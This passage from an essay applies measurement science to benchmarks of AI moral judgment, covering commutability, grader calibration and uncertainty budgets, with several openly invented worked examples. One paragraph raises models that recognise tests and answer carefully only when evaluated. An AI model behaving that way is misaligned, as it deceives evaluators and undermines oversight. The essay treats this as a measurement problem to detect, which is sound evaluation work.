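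The cause is often the *matrix*, which is everything in a sample except the substance being measured. In one example from Theodorsson's glossary, the thickness of blood plasma affects a measurement of its sodium. Calibrating tests with a commutable material can bring their results much closer together. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* reports that tests for a protein related to iron levels gave results for the same patient's sample that differed by 1.6 to 8.1 mg/L, depending on the sample. After the manufacturers calibrated their tests with the WHO material, the differences fell to between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L.

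The matrix of a moral case would be everything in the text that has no moral relevance, such as the rota, the weather and the writer's style. Published cases have very little matrix. In one, a nurse named Mei "faces a moral dilemma" about a digital record system. The text then lists only the system's benefit and, "as a side effect", the discomfort of some elderly patients.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports the two experiments mentioned earlier, which together are a rough test of commutability. In the first, six language models and 22 people recruited online responded to 12 short cases from four published datasets, including the case about Mei. They identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, drew a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers, without knowing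 who or what had written them, and chose the better one on each of these five points.

The second experiment followed the same procedure with 12 new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. It had 586 assessors and added answers from professional philosophers. The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Rasch model for reading tests. In this case, *p* is the chance that an assessor prefers an AI model's answer to the human one, and the AI model's advantage, *β*, replaces the difference between ability and difficulty. The table shows the results for picking out relevant features, with *p* calculated from *β*. A dash means no statistically significant difference from people.

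| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did significantly worse than people on the published cases, but three did on the new ones. Claude went from slightly better than people to clearly worse. A hospital that had chosen Claude for its results on the published cases would have been misled about how Claude handles messier ones. The models also ranked in a different order on the two sets. The weakness on the new cases was mostly in noticing what mattered. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighting the features of those cases, but no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

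These effects are modest. Even Claude's answers would win about four comparisons out of ten. The new cases were both noisier and unpublished. The models may have been trained on the published cases, so the drop could come from the noise, the loss of that advantage, or both. Most of the first group of assessors lived in North America and most of the second in Britain, which may also have made a difference. The researchers used the best of several human answers to each case, so they compared the models with a careful person rather than an average one.

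The philosophers' answers did no better than other people's, which could count against expert panels. But the judges weren't philosophers, and may not have recognised or valued what the experts did well.

By the time Kilov and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, newer models had replaced all six. That month, largely the same team released results for eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 cases they had built for the new study. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first in its clean form and then with distractions such as irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat. The team turned the lists into vectors, strings of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how similar they were, with a score of 1 indicating the same meaning.

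Answers to the clean and noisy versions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for answers to unrelated cases. A very small model often fell to about the level of unrelated cases, so the method can detect at least some failures. Lazar, who took part in both studies, concludes that leading models "see right through the noise" for all practical purposes.

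That conclusion is probably too strong. To take another invented example, suppose a model lists five features for the nurse's case. With noise added, it still finds four, each with a similarity of 0.9, but misses that nobody has told the patient, so the fifth scores only 0.6. The average is 0.84, which looks like a typical success, although the model has missed what may be the most important feature. The noise did change how many features most models listed. Kilov and colleagues see this as a change of format, but admit they can't rule out a change in moral content. They also note that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time.

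The new study suggests that noise alone is much less of a problem for recent models, but it has no human answers to the noisy cases, so it doesn't repeat the comparison in which older models did worse than people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* found larger effects with some of the same emotional stories. In the hard cases from MoralChoice, the stories changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Even in the easy cases, unpleasant stories made one small Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose the moral action. But three of the four models were very small, and the effects on the fourth, GPT-4.1, were weaker. That paper also looked at verdicts, which might change even if the list of relevant features doesn't.

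Real questions differ from reference cases in morally relevant ways too. Sauter and Schirmer changed the context of the MoralChoice cases, for example by turning a stranger into a relative or stating the good that breaking a rule would do. People's judgments shifted most when the case involved someone close to them, while most models reacted more strongly to the consequences. Agreement on the original cases did not predict whether a model's judgments would shift as people's did. One small model agreed with people on only 35% of the original cases, but for two of the three types of change, its shifts were closer to people's than GPT-4o mini's were. A model might therefore agree with a panel on the standard nurse case but disagree when the colleague is the nurse's sister.

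Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that commutability holds only for particular pairs of measurement procedures. A set of cases suitable for comparing nurses with one model may therefore be unsuitable for the next, so producers would have to repeat the check for every new model.

According to *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, this check isn't routine even for viruses, partly because such studies are hard to organise. It is also difficult to get enough material from patients, so producers grow the virus in tissue culture, and the result can behave differently in whole blood. Moral benchmarks have a similar problem. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases in MORPH-1K from themes that Claude Opus 4.6 suggested, and both were among the models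 tested. Cases written by models may be easier for models than messages from tired nurses.

The closest thing to pooled human serum would be real, anonymized questions that nurses agree to share. A panel would judge a sample of these as well as the reference cases, and testers would check whether each model's judgments relate to the panel's in the same way on both. This would be slow and expensive. Panel members would also have to work with missing facts, and some might reasonably refuse to give a verdict. But without such a check, a good score on tidy reference cases is little evidence that nurses will get good advice.

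### Leaks, drift and expiry dates

Unlike a scale, which can't learn the value of the weight used to test it, an AI model can learn the expected answer to a published case if the case gets into its training data, without getting better at similar cases. It may also learn the style of a good answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments behind it. Publishing examples of good answers would make this imitation easier.

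Producers can slow this down by keeping cases private. MoReBench, for example, has released only 500 of its 1,000 cases. But outsiders can't check private cases for bias, which they have good reason to do when the subject is ethics. The cases also become less secret with use, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send them to its developer's computers.

Replacement batches are another option. The process behind MORPH-1K produced 4,532 cases and can produce more. The team rejected 318 of them and selected 1,000 from the rest. New cases for MORPH-1K don't need assigned values because it compares a model only with itself, but a panel would have to judge each new batch of a reference material to assign its values.

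An old model can help show whether a batch has leaked. Suppose an open model, finished before anyone wrote either batch, scores 70% on both, while a new model scores 90% on the old batch and 78% on the replacement. The batches seem about equally hard, so the 12-point gap suggests the new model has learned some of the old answers, though the replacement might simply be harder for that model.

New cases don't help if models can tell they are being tested. Lazar mentions this as a difficulty for planned tests of whether models will help people evade the orders of illegitimate regimes. A model that answers carefully in tests and carelessly elsewhere is like a shop scale rigged to read correctly only under an inspector's weights. This is also a failure of commutability, and realistic cases are probably the best defence against it.

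People's opinions also change. If hospitals stop punishing staff for mistakes, the share of nurses who say "must report" might rise from 60% to 75% in a few years (also invented). The old value would still correctly record what nurses thought at the time, but not what they think now. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date, and its producer should repeat the survey before then. Unlike drift in a weight, which is a fault that laboratories correct for, drift in moral opinion may be an improvement, and a developer who kept training models to match the old value would be working against it.

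### A sample certificate

Everything in this certificate is invented, including the survey. It also isn't strictly a certificate, because a certified material, as defined in Theodorsson's glossary, needs documentation from an authoritative body, and no such body exists for moral cases.

| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Material | Nurse case, version 2, from a batch of 80 nursing cases |
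| Text | You are a nurse. A colleague confused two similar bottles and gave a patient the wrong vitamin tablet. It did no harm, and nobody has told the patient. The hospital asks staff to report all errors but doesn't punish those who don't. Your colleague hasn't reported this one and doesn't plan to. Must you report it, or may you stay silent? |
| Permitted answers | "Must report", "may stay silent" |
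| Measurand | Share of nurses on the national register who choose "must report" for this exact text, March 2026 |
| Reference panel | 400 nurses, chosen at random, who answered alone and under supervision to rule out AI assistance |
| Assigned value | 62% (248 of 400) |
| Uncertainty | ±5 percentage points with 95% confidence, covering only chance in the choice of nurses |
| Value after deliberation | 7, 8, 10 and 11 votes for "must report" in four separate panels of 12. Not combined with the assigned value |
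| Morally correct answer | Not assigned |
| Commutability | Checked for the whole batch against 200 real messages from nurses. Model A recommends reporting 8 points more often than nurses on the batch and 10 points more often on the messages: acceptable. Model B is 8 points above nurses on the batch and 15 points below on the messages: don't use |
| Intended use | Together with the rest of the batch, comparing a model's answers with the views of nurses |
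| Not suitable for | Showing that a model is ethical, representing patients' views, or deciding what a nurse should do |
| Access | Private. The producer records every model tested and the date |
| Expiry | 31 March 2028, or earlier if the text leaks or national reporting rules change |

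## How would an automated grader's score be traced back to the reference?

The invented certificate for the nurse's case records that 62% of nurses chose "must report" over "may stay silent". A nurse who asks an AI system for advice usually gets a few paragraphs instead of one of these labels. One model might suggest talking to the colleague first, and then "probably" reporting the error if that doesn't help. Someone has to decide which label fits this advice before the model can be compared with the nurses.

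The grader is the person or AI model that makes this decision. Evaluators increasingly use AI models because people grade slowly. A grader is an instrument like the kitchen scale, and its readings can be off. For example, a grader that treats every polite suggestion as permission to stay silent will make a strict model look lenient.

### Four links from the panel to the score

The certificate alone is no help in checking a grader, because its value belongs to the case and not to any particular answer. The makers of the standard would also need sample answers with assigned values. They could show 50 nurses from the panel 100 answers written by various models, and ask whether each one tells the nurse to report the error. If 46 of the 50 think that an answer does, 46 out of 50 is its assigned value. (The numbers here and in the rest of this example are invented.) The whole chain might then look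 like this:

| Link | What people compare | What they record | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel to cases and sample answers | Nothing, since the panel's judgments set the values by agreement | Who judged, how they were chosen, the exact texts, all votes and the date | Nobody knows who judged, the text has changed, or the values have expired |
| Sample answers to trained human raters | The raters' grades with the panel's values | Each rater's errors in both directions | Raters saw the values beforehand, or only ever compare themselves with each other |
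| Human raters to AI grader | Both sets of grades for the same new answers | The grader's version, instructions, settings and errors in both directions | The provider updates the grader, or the tested model writes very different answers |
| AI grader to the tested model's score | The model's corrected share of "must report" answers with the panel's share | Every answer, grade and correction | Evaluators skip the correction or leave out uncertainty from earlier links |

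The human raters are there for convenience, like the working standards between NIST's reference weights and a shop scale. A few trained raters can read hundreds of new answers every time a developer releases a model, which the panel of fifty nurses can't do. If an evaluator could compare the AI grader directly with the panel, the chain would be shorter and the result less uncertain.

Training can do harm as well as good. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* describes a common rule for marking tests, under which a third rater's mark replaces the more discrepant of the first two when they differ by more than one category. Raters who are too often discrepant get more training or lose their jobs, which pressures them to conform to an "imaginary consensus". Raters trained this way will agree very well with one another, even if they have all drifted away from the panel.

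Suppose the raters grade 400 new answers, half as "must report" and half as "may stay silent". The AI grader agrees on 180 of the first 200, but it also grades 40 of the other 200 as "must report". Evaluators then use it on a new model, and it grades 83% of that model's answers as "must report". If *p* is the share that the human raters would have found, the grader should report

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.83

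which gives *p* = 0.9. By the raters' standard, 90% of the answers tell the nurse to report, so the model is 28 points above the nurses' 62%, not 21. This correction does the same job as subtracting 30 g from the scale's reading. A similar one could allow for the raters' own errors relative to the panel.

The grader agreed with the raters on 340 of 400 answers, or 85%. Correcting its score also requires knowing how often it errs in each direction, because a grader with the opposite bias could agree just as often. The correction works only if each error rate is about the same on the new model's answers as on these 400. The remaining error's contribution to the total uncertainty is calculated separately.

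### A complete record of who voted

Some evaluators use "traceability" to mean something else. Cho (2025), in *GrandJury*, promises "complete traceability" for judging AI outputs that have no correct answer. People vote on an output according to a published rubric, and the system stores each vote with the time, a pseudonymous ID for the voter and the rubric they used. It combines the votes so that older ones gradually lose weight:

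new score = *α* × old score + (1 − *α*) × average of the new votes

Here *α* = e^(−*λt*), where *t* is the time since the last batch of votes and *λ* determines how fast old votes fade. In Cho's example, the old score is 0.72, three days have passed and *λ* is 0.1 per day, so *α* is about 0.74. Three new votes of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 then raise the score to 0.73.

Anyone with access to the records can work back from 0.73 to these three votes. This *audit trail* lets evaluators remove a voter's votes and recalculate if they discover that the voter let an AI system answer. The records show who voted and when, but not how these voters compare with anyone else. Suppose voters at one hospital give an answer 0.9 on average, and voters at another give the same answer 0.5. We can't tell from the records whether the first group is lenient or the second is strict.

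Metrological traceability requires calibrations as well as documentation, and GrandJury provides only documentation. To calibrate the two groups, evaluators would have to give both the same sample answers with assigned values. Cho leaves out reference answers on purpose. The demonstration consists of 149 jokes from 31 models, and users must collect the votes. Cho wants to show where people disagree and how their opinions change, without declaring winners, and an audit trail may be enough for that. It isn't enough for comparing scores, especially since two outputs with identical votes can get different scores if the votes arrived in different orders.

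### MoReBench

*MoReBench (2025)*, the benchmark of 1,000 moral cases with marking criteria by philosophers, comes closest to a working chain. The research team recruited 53 experts, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates and more than half from the United States. For each case, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). For the nurse's case, an invented criterion might be "mentions that nobody has told the patient", with a weight of +2. A second expert reviewed the list and could change it, and then the research team reviewed it. This produced 23,018 criteria.

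To find a good AI grader, the team had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each respond to 100 randomly chosen cases. Two experts independently marked whether each response met each criterion. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. Kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agree. If both experts marked half of the criteria as met, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.75 would mean that they agreed 87.5% of the time.

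The team then randomly chose one of the two experts' labels as the "ground truth" for 7,176 pairs of responses and criteria. If the experts agreed on 87.5% of the pairs, they disagreed on about 900, and the random choice determined the label for those.

The AI graders marked the same pairs, and the team scored the graders with *macro-F1*. This is the average of how well a grader identifies criteria that a response meets and criteria that it doesn't, so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common label. The team calculated it for five categories: the responses of each of the three models, cases where an AI advises someone, and cases where an AI acts by itself. Each grader's result was its lowest figure, so a grader that was accurate on GPT-5's responses but not on DeepSeek's would get a low result.

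GPT-5 came first with 77.5 out of 100 and cost $156.12. GPT-oss-120b, a smaller open model, scored 76.3 for $1.91, and the team used it from then on. The paper doesn't compare these scores with a human grader's, but we can estimate what a human would score. If the two experts marked the same share of criteria as met, a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro-F1 of 87.5 for one expert against the other. So the AI grader probably makes more mistakes than a second expert would, although part of the gap comes from comparing its worst category with the experts' overall agreement.

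MoReBench thus has documented cases, human raters and an AI grader compared with those raters, but no reference panel. One expert and a few reviewers determined the criteria for each case, and nobody knows how different the list would be if other experts had written it. The kappa of 0.75 doesn't measure that difference, because it covers only agreement on whether a response meets the criteria. Two experts could agree on that every time and both think the criteria are bad.

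The team tried to check whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, experts wrote good arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and other experts wrote good arguments for the alternative. The two groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, were not significantly different. But this test was unlikely to detect a bias, because of the random assignment. If the criteria for a case favour reporting, they raise the scores of whichever group argued for reporting, and that is about equally likely to be either group. The averages would be similar even if the criteria for every case were biased. The size of the difference within each case would have been more informative. A related test was more successful: reasoning that experts deliberately wrote at low, medium or high quality received significantly different scores.

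The step from grader to published score is also incomplete. The team doesn't correct the grader's marks for its known errors. Most of the published scores are for "thinking traces", the reasoning that models write before they respond, whereas the experts seem to have marked the final responses. A grader that does well on polished responses may do worse on rambling traces. GPT-oss-120b also graded its own traces, although its scores were unremarkable. The score has two versions, one of which penalises length. In three model families, the smallest model scored highest without the penalty and the largest scored highest with it.

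### Comparing a grader with people

MoReBench at least checks its grader against human judgment, which is now official advice. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advised evaluators in its *Best Practice* to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. The network separately advised them to keep logs of the grader's work. But the guidance mostly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, which include many moral tests. It also sets no minimum level of agreement and doesn't specify whose judgments to use.

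Whether an automated grader looks biased can depend on which people it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information (2026)*, clinicians and four AI graders judged whether a medical AI had responded appropriately to the same 50 items. One independent clinician approved 52% of the responses and another approved 70%. The AI graders approved roughly 66% to 84%, which is 14 to 32 percentage points more than the stricter clinician. The strictest AI grader was therefore lenient compared with the first clinician but slightly harsh compared with the second.

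Adding more AI graders wouldn't settle this, because all four could agree and still be wrong relative to a person. *LLMs Judging LLMs* similarly argues that evaluators who use AI graders without any trusted scores account for chance in the sample but ignore their uncertainty about how good the graders are.

AI graders aren't very consistent with themselves. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information (2025)*, AI graders scored each response ten times. At least one in five scores differed from the grader's most frequent score for that response. Averaging several scores would reduce this variation but would not remove a constant bias.

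A grader that works for one task may also fail at another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product (2026)*, three people and an AI grader scored participants' work with the same rubrics. For AI-generated images, which raters could compare with a clear target, the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.575 with the people's average. For made-up acronyms, which raters had to judge partly by how funny they found them, the correlation was only 0.156. The people often disagreed about the acronyms too. A grader that reliably detects whether an answer mentions the patient may therefore be poor at judging whether the answer is kind.

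On items where people disagree, AI graders can look better than people for purely statistical reasons. Suppose two nurses rate an answer's kindness as 1 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and evaluators treat the median, 2, as correct. An AI grader that gives a 2 matches it perfectly, while the nurses are two points apart. But a third nurse might also have given a 2. A fairer method is to leave out one person at a time and measure how closely that person's rating matches the median of the others.

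*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three sets of ratings from software engineering. The best AI graders from the original studies did worse overall than the person left out. In one set, six people had rated short descriptions of code changes, and their ratings differed by at least two points on nearly half of the descriptions. GPT-4 seemed to beat people at judging how well these contested descriptions explained the reason for a change, but its advantage shrank under the fairer comparison.

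In another set, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to beat people at judging contested summaries of code. He and colleagues then put a person in the AI grader's place, and that person also seemed to beat the other people. This happened because the team had selected summaries that the other raters disagreed about, so those raters were bound to agree poorly with one another. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the original graders. The ratings were about software, but the same statistical problem would arise with moral answers, where contested items are probably more common.

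### When more than one grade is defensible

These comparisons still treat one grade as the target for each answer. He and colleagues use the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating a combination of conflicting ratings as the only correct one. Raters could disagree about the model that suggested "probably" reporting the error. One might grade its answer as "must report" because it ends up advising the nurse to report, and another as "may stay silent" because "probably" leaves the nurse a choice. A careful rater might accept both grades, but most forms allow only one.

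Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this condition *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and show that it can lead evaluators to choose the wrong grader. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers clearly deserve one of two grades, and the other 30 could reasonably get either. When human raters have to choose, they grade all 30 as "may stay silent".

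- Grader A is right about all 70 clear answers and grades the other 30 as "must report". It agrees with the raters on 70 answers.
- Grader B is wrong about 15 of the clear answers but grades the other 30 as "may stay silent". It agrees with the raters on 85 answers.

An evaluator who chooses by agreement with the raters would pick B, although all of A's grades are defensible and 15 of B's are wrong. If the raters could tick every grade they find reasonable, A would match them on all 100 answers and B on 85.

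Guerdan and colleagues tested this with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models as graders. They compared two ways of selecting a grader. The usual way measures agreement with a single forced choice, while the other uses all the ratings that people found reasonable. Graders selected the usual way performed up to 31% worse, though the typical loss was smaller.

An early version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* includes a case study on toxic online comments. People had labelled each comment as very toxic, toxic, or "not toxic or hard to say". Some who chose the last label might also have accepted "toxic", but the data didn't show how many, so the researchers tried several assumptions. They then checked how often each AI grader would make the same decision as people about whether to hide a comment:

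| Share who would also have accepted "toxic" (assumed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The two graders swap places in the ranking, even though the labels people gave are the same in every row. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when a task allows several reasonable ratings, nobody can work out from forced choices alone which ratings people would have accepted, so evaluators have to ask them.

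Better instructions can also help. For example, the makers of a standard could specify that "you should probably report it" counts as "must report". In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings on a vague one. But these instructions only clarify what an answer means. Criteria that judge whether its advice is good, such as "gives enough weight to loyalty", will still have several defensible grades.

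### Inferring a hidden true label

Statisticians have another way to deal with raters who disagree, called *latent-class methods*, which assume that each item has a true label that nobody can see and infer it from the pattern of votes. The best-known one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates how often each rater labels each kind of item correctly. With two labels, "yes" and "no", these rates are the rater's *sensitivity* (the chance of voting "yes" when the true label is "yes") and *specificity* (the chance of voting "no" when it is "no"). The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority votes, and uses it to estimate each rater's accuracy. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

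The method works well if some raters simply miss things. Suppose ten people check whether an answer mentions the patient, and two of them only skim it. Their votes will often differ from everyone else's, so they will get less weight. But when people disagree about what the nurse should do, the same calculation gives strange results. Suppose ten nurses vote six to four for "must report", we assume that each is right 80% of the time, and both labels are equally likely at the start. Each vote then changes the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in one direction or the other, so the odds that "must report" is the true label are

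(0.8 / 0.2)^(6 − 4) = 16 to 1

or about 94%. If 100 nurses split 60 to 40, the odds are 4^20 to 1, which is about a trillion to one. The result becomes more certain as researchers ask more people, although the nurses are exactly as divided as before.

This would be correct if all the nurses were independently trying to detect the same fact. But if the 40 care more about loyalty than the 60 do, they haven't overlooked anything. The method would still treat them as inaccurate raters, and if they voted together on other cases, it would discount their votes there too. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) call Dawid and Skene's model "justifiably popular" but find that it misses some patterns in real ratings. Their version also allows for differences between items, such as how difficult each one is and how easily raters can guess its label. This makes it more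 realistic for many tasks, but it still assumes that each item has one true label, so it can't represent a case with two acceptable answers.

A moral realist may accept that there is one true label, but the calculation also assumes that the nurses are usually right. If each nurse were right only 20% of the time, the same six-to-four vote would give odds of 16 to 1 *against* "must report". The votes fit both assumptions equally well, so they can't show which one is right. So although latent-class methods are useful for checking how accurately raters read an answer, they can't establish a correct verdict from the panel's 62%.

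## What belongs in the uncertainty budget of a moral score?

Suppose a model's advice matches the majority verdict of a panel of nurses on 72% of test cases, for a score of 0.72. The same model might have scored 0.68 or 0.77 with other cases, a reworded instruction or a stricter grader. An *uncertainty budget* lists these sources of uncertainty, the size of each one and how they combine. Without it, nobody can tell whether another model that scores 0.78 really agrees with the nurses more often.

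### How metrologists build a budget

The usual method comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the core of a series that metrologists call the GUM (*Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*). It grew out of a late-1970s survey of national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted an international procedure for stating uncertainty, but they didn't agree on what it should be.

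The method starts with a *measurement model*, a formula that includes everything that noticeably affects the result. For the kitchen scale, the mass is the reading minus a correction of 30 g. Nobody knows the correction exactly, so it needs its own uncertainty.

Next, the evaluator gives each input a *standard uncertainty*, an uncertainty stated as a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of values from their average). The evaluator can estimate it from repeated observations, which metrologists call a Type A evaluation. In an example from JCGM, 20 temperature readings average 100.14 °C and have a standard deviation of 1.49 °C. The average of 20 readings varies less than a single reading by a factor of √20, so its standard uncertainty is 1.49/√20 = 0.33 °C.

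A Type B evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a certificate or experience with similar instruments. If a handbook gives only a maximum error of *a*, the evaluator can treat all errors within ±*a* as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of *a*/√3. Type A evaluations can be rough too, since a standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%.

The evaluator then combines the inputs. If they are independent, the standard uncertainty *u* of the result follows from

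*u*² = (*c*₁*u*₁)² + (*c*₂*u*₂)² + …

where each *c* is a *sensitivity coefficient*, the amount by which the result changes when that input changes by one unit. When the model only adds and subtracts inputs, every coefficient is 1 or −1, and *u* is the square root of the sum of the squares. A voltage with independent uncertainties of 12 and 8.7 microvolts has a combined uncertainty of 15 microvolts, not 20.7, because independent errors partly offset each other.

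Finally, the evaluator can multiply *u* by a *coverage factor*, usually between 2 and 3, to get a range that probably contains the value. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a factor of 2 gives a range with about a 95% chance of containing it.

The same formula gives the uncertainty of the corrected grader score from the previous section. The AI grader recognised 90% of the "must report" answers and wrongly gave that grade to 20% of the others. Evaluators used these rates to correct the share of "must report" answers from 83% to 90%. But each rate came from only 200 answers, so their standard uncertainties are √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021 and √(0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.028. The sensitivity coefficients are about 1.29 and 0.14 in absolute value, so the rates contribute 0.027 and 0.004, which combine to 0.028. At a coverage factor of 2, the corrected share is 90%, give or take 6 points, excluding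 other sources of uncertainty.

JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the series, notes that the 2008 guidance mainly concerns well-characterised physical quantities. The arithmetic still works for a moral score, because the score is a number that comes from counting matches, but good values for the inputs are harder to find. The method also can't account for blunders or for biases nobody has recognised.

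### How large are the errors in moral tests?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) provide the most detailed figures in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had four models judge 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict. Another model then changed the posts in ways that should not affect the moral conflict. Two people checked 100 of the changed posts and found the conflict intact in every one.

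The researchers also changed the instructions on a smaller set of cases. The table shows how many verdicts changed. The first row is the share of posts whose verdict varied across three identical runs.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs) | 4% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
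| Point of view, such as "I" to "the main person" | 17% | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| No instructions, so the model gives free advice | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

The system prompt is a separate message in which developers tell a model how to behave. Moving the same instructions there adds no information about the case, but it led GPT-4.1 to change its verdict on 39% of the posts. Models that reason at length before answering still changed about 19% of their verdicts.

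Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits have no more effect than asking again, but the edits probably had a small effect of their own. Three runs on the same post give the verdict several chances to change, whereas each edited post got only one new verdict. A fairer figure for asking again would be between a third and two thirds of the one in the first row.

An evaluator can't enter any of these percentages directly in an uncertainty budget, because changed verdicts can offset each other. If 24 of 100 verdicts change, the score could move by as much as 24 points, or not at all if the model gains 12 matches with the panel and loses 12. The evaluator therefore has to recalculate the score for each wording and see how much it varies.

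Some changes push verdicts in one direction. When the models gave free-form advice, the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, partly because the models often avoided blaming anyone. The nurse who asks for help gets free-form advice, so this shift is a serious problem for tests with fixed answers. Correcting for the shift, or testing free-form advice directly, is better than treating it as random error.

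Irrelevant context can also shift scores in one direction. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* draws on experiments in which people seemed to be more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower. The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 images, each set split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a smelly drunk at a train station grabs the reader's sleeve. The researchers put each story before an unrelated moral question and linked the two with the word "Later".

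For GPT-4.1, the large shifts described earlier for the hard MoralChoice cases mostly cancelled out. Unpleasant stories changed its probability of choosing an action by 11 percentage points in a typical case, but its average probability of choosing the action listed first in the dataset fell only from 68% to 66%. A score averaged over many cases could therefore look stable while the advice on individual cases changed a lot.

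The shifts didn't cancel out when models judged other people's behaviour in 500 everyday situations from a dataset called Norm Bank. GPT-4.1's average probability of answering "It's wrong" rose from 55% to 87% after unpleasant stories, compared with 61% after neutral stories. The story was in the system prompt and addressed the model as "you", so the model may have been playing the person in the story. That would be a reasonable way to interpret an unusual prompt, and it is unclear how often real users would cause the same effect.

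Adding any story at all sometimes had more effect than the story's content. On easy MoralChoice cases, a small Llama model chose the moral action with 96% probability without a story, 75% after neutral stories and 66% after unpleasant ones. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive to it.

Whether the effects of distracting details belong in the uncertainty budget depends on the measurand. They don't belong if the score is supposed to describe agreement on the cases exactly as written, but they do if it is supposed to predict advice to tired nurses who describe their whole shift. In that case, the evaluator should include realistic distractions in the test.

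**Option order** is easier to handle. Before retraining a small model, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that reversing the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios. The distractor study asked each MoralChoice question in both orders and averaged the results, which takes little extra work and removes much of the problem.

**The choice of cases** adds uncertainty through both sampling and the mix of cases. If the cases are a random sample from a larger collection, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of cases. For a score of 0.72, that is 0.045 with 100 cases and 0.021 with 450. But adding cases won't help if the collection has an unsuitable mix. According to MINT Research, models met an average of 41.5% of MoReBench's criteria for logical reasoning and 77.5% of those for avoiding harm. Weighting the two equally would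 give an average of 59.5%, while giving harm three quarters of the weight would raise it to 68.5%.

Evaluators also can't copy a budget unchanged from one set of cases to another. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed both people or neither were much less stable than verdicts that blamed only the other person. A benchmark full of ambiguous cases will probably need larger entries for wording and repeats.

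**Grader error** is harder to estimate because people disagree about how to read an answer. In the Reddit study, two people sorted 100 pieces of free-form advice into the five verdicts and agreed on 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when deciding only whether the advice put any blame on the narrator. The sample contained extra ambiguous answers, so typical agreement may be higher. In the medical study from the previous section, AI graders' approval rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher than the stricter clinician's. Without a correction, grader error could easily be larger than everything else in the budget.

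There is little direct evidence on **panel composition**, but simple probability suggests its effect on small panels. If 60% of all nurses would choose "must report", a random panel of ten has a 17% chance of a majority for "may stay silent" and a 20% chance of a tie. With 400 nurses, a majority for "may stay silent" is very unlikely. Panel composition therefore adds the most uncertainty when panels are small and the benchmark has many cases on which people are closely divided.

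### A worked budget for a score of 0.72

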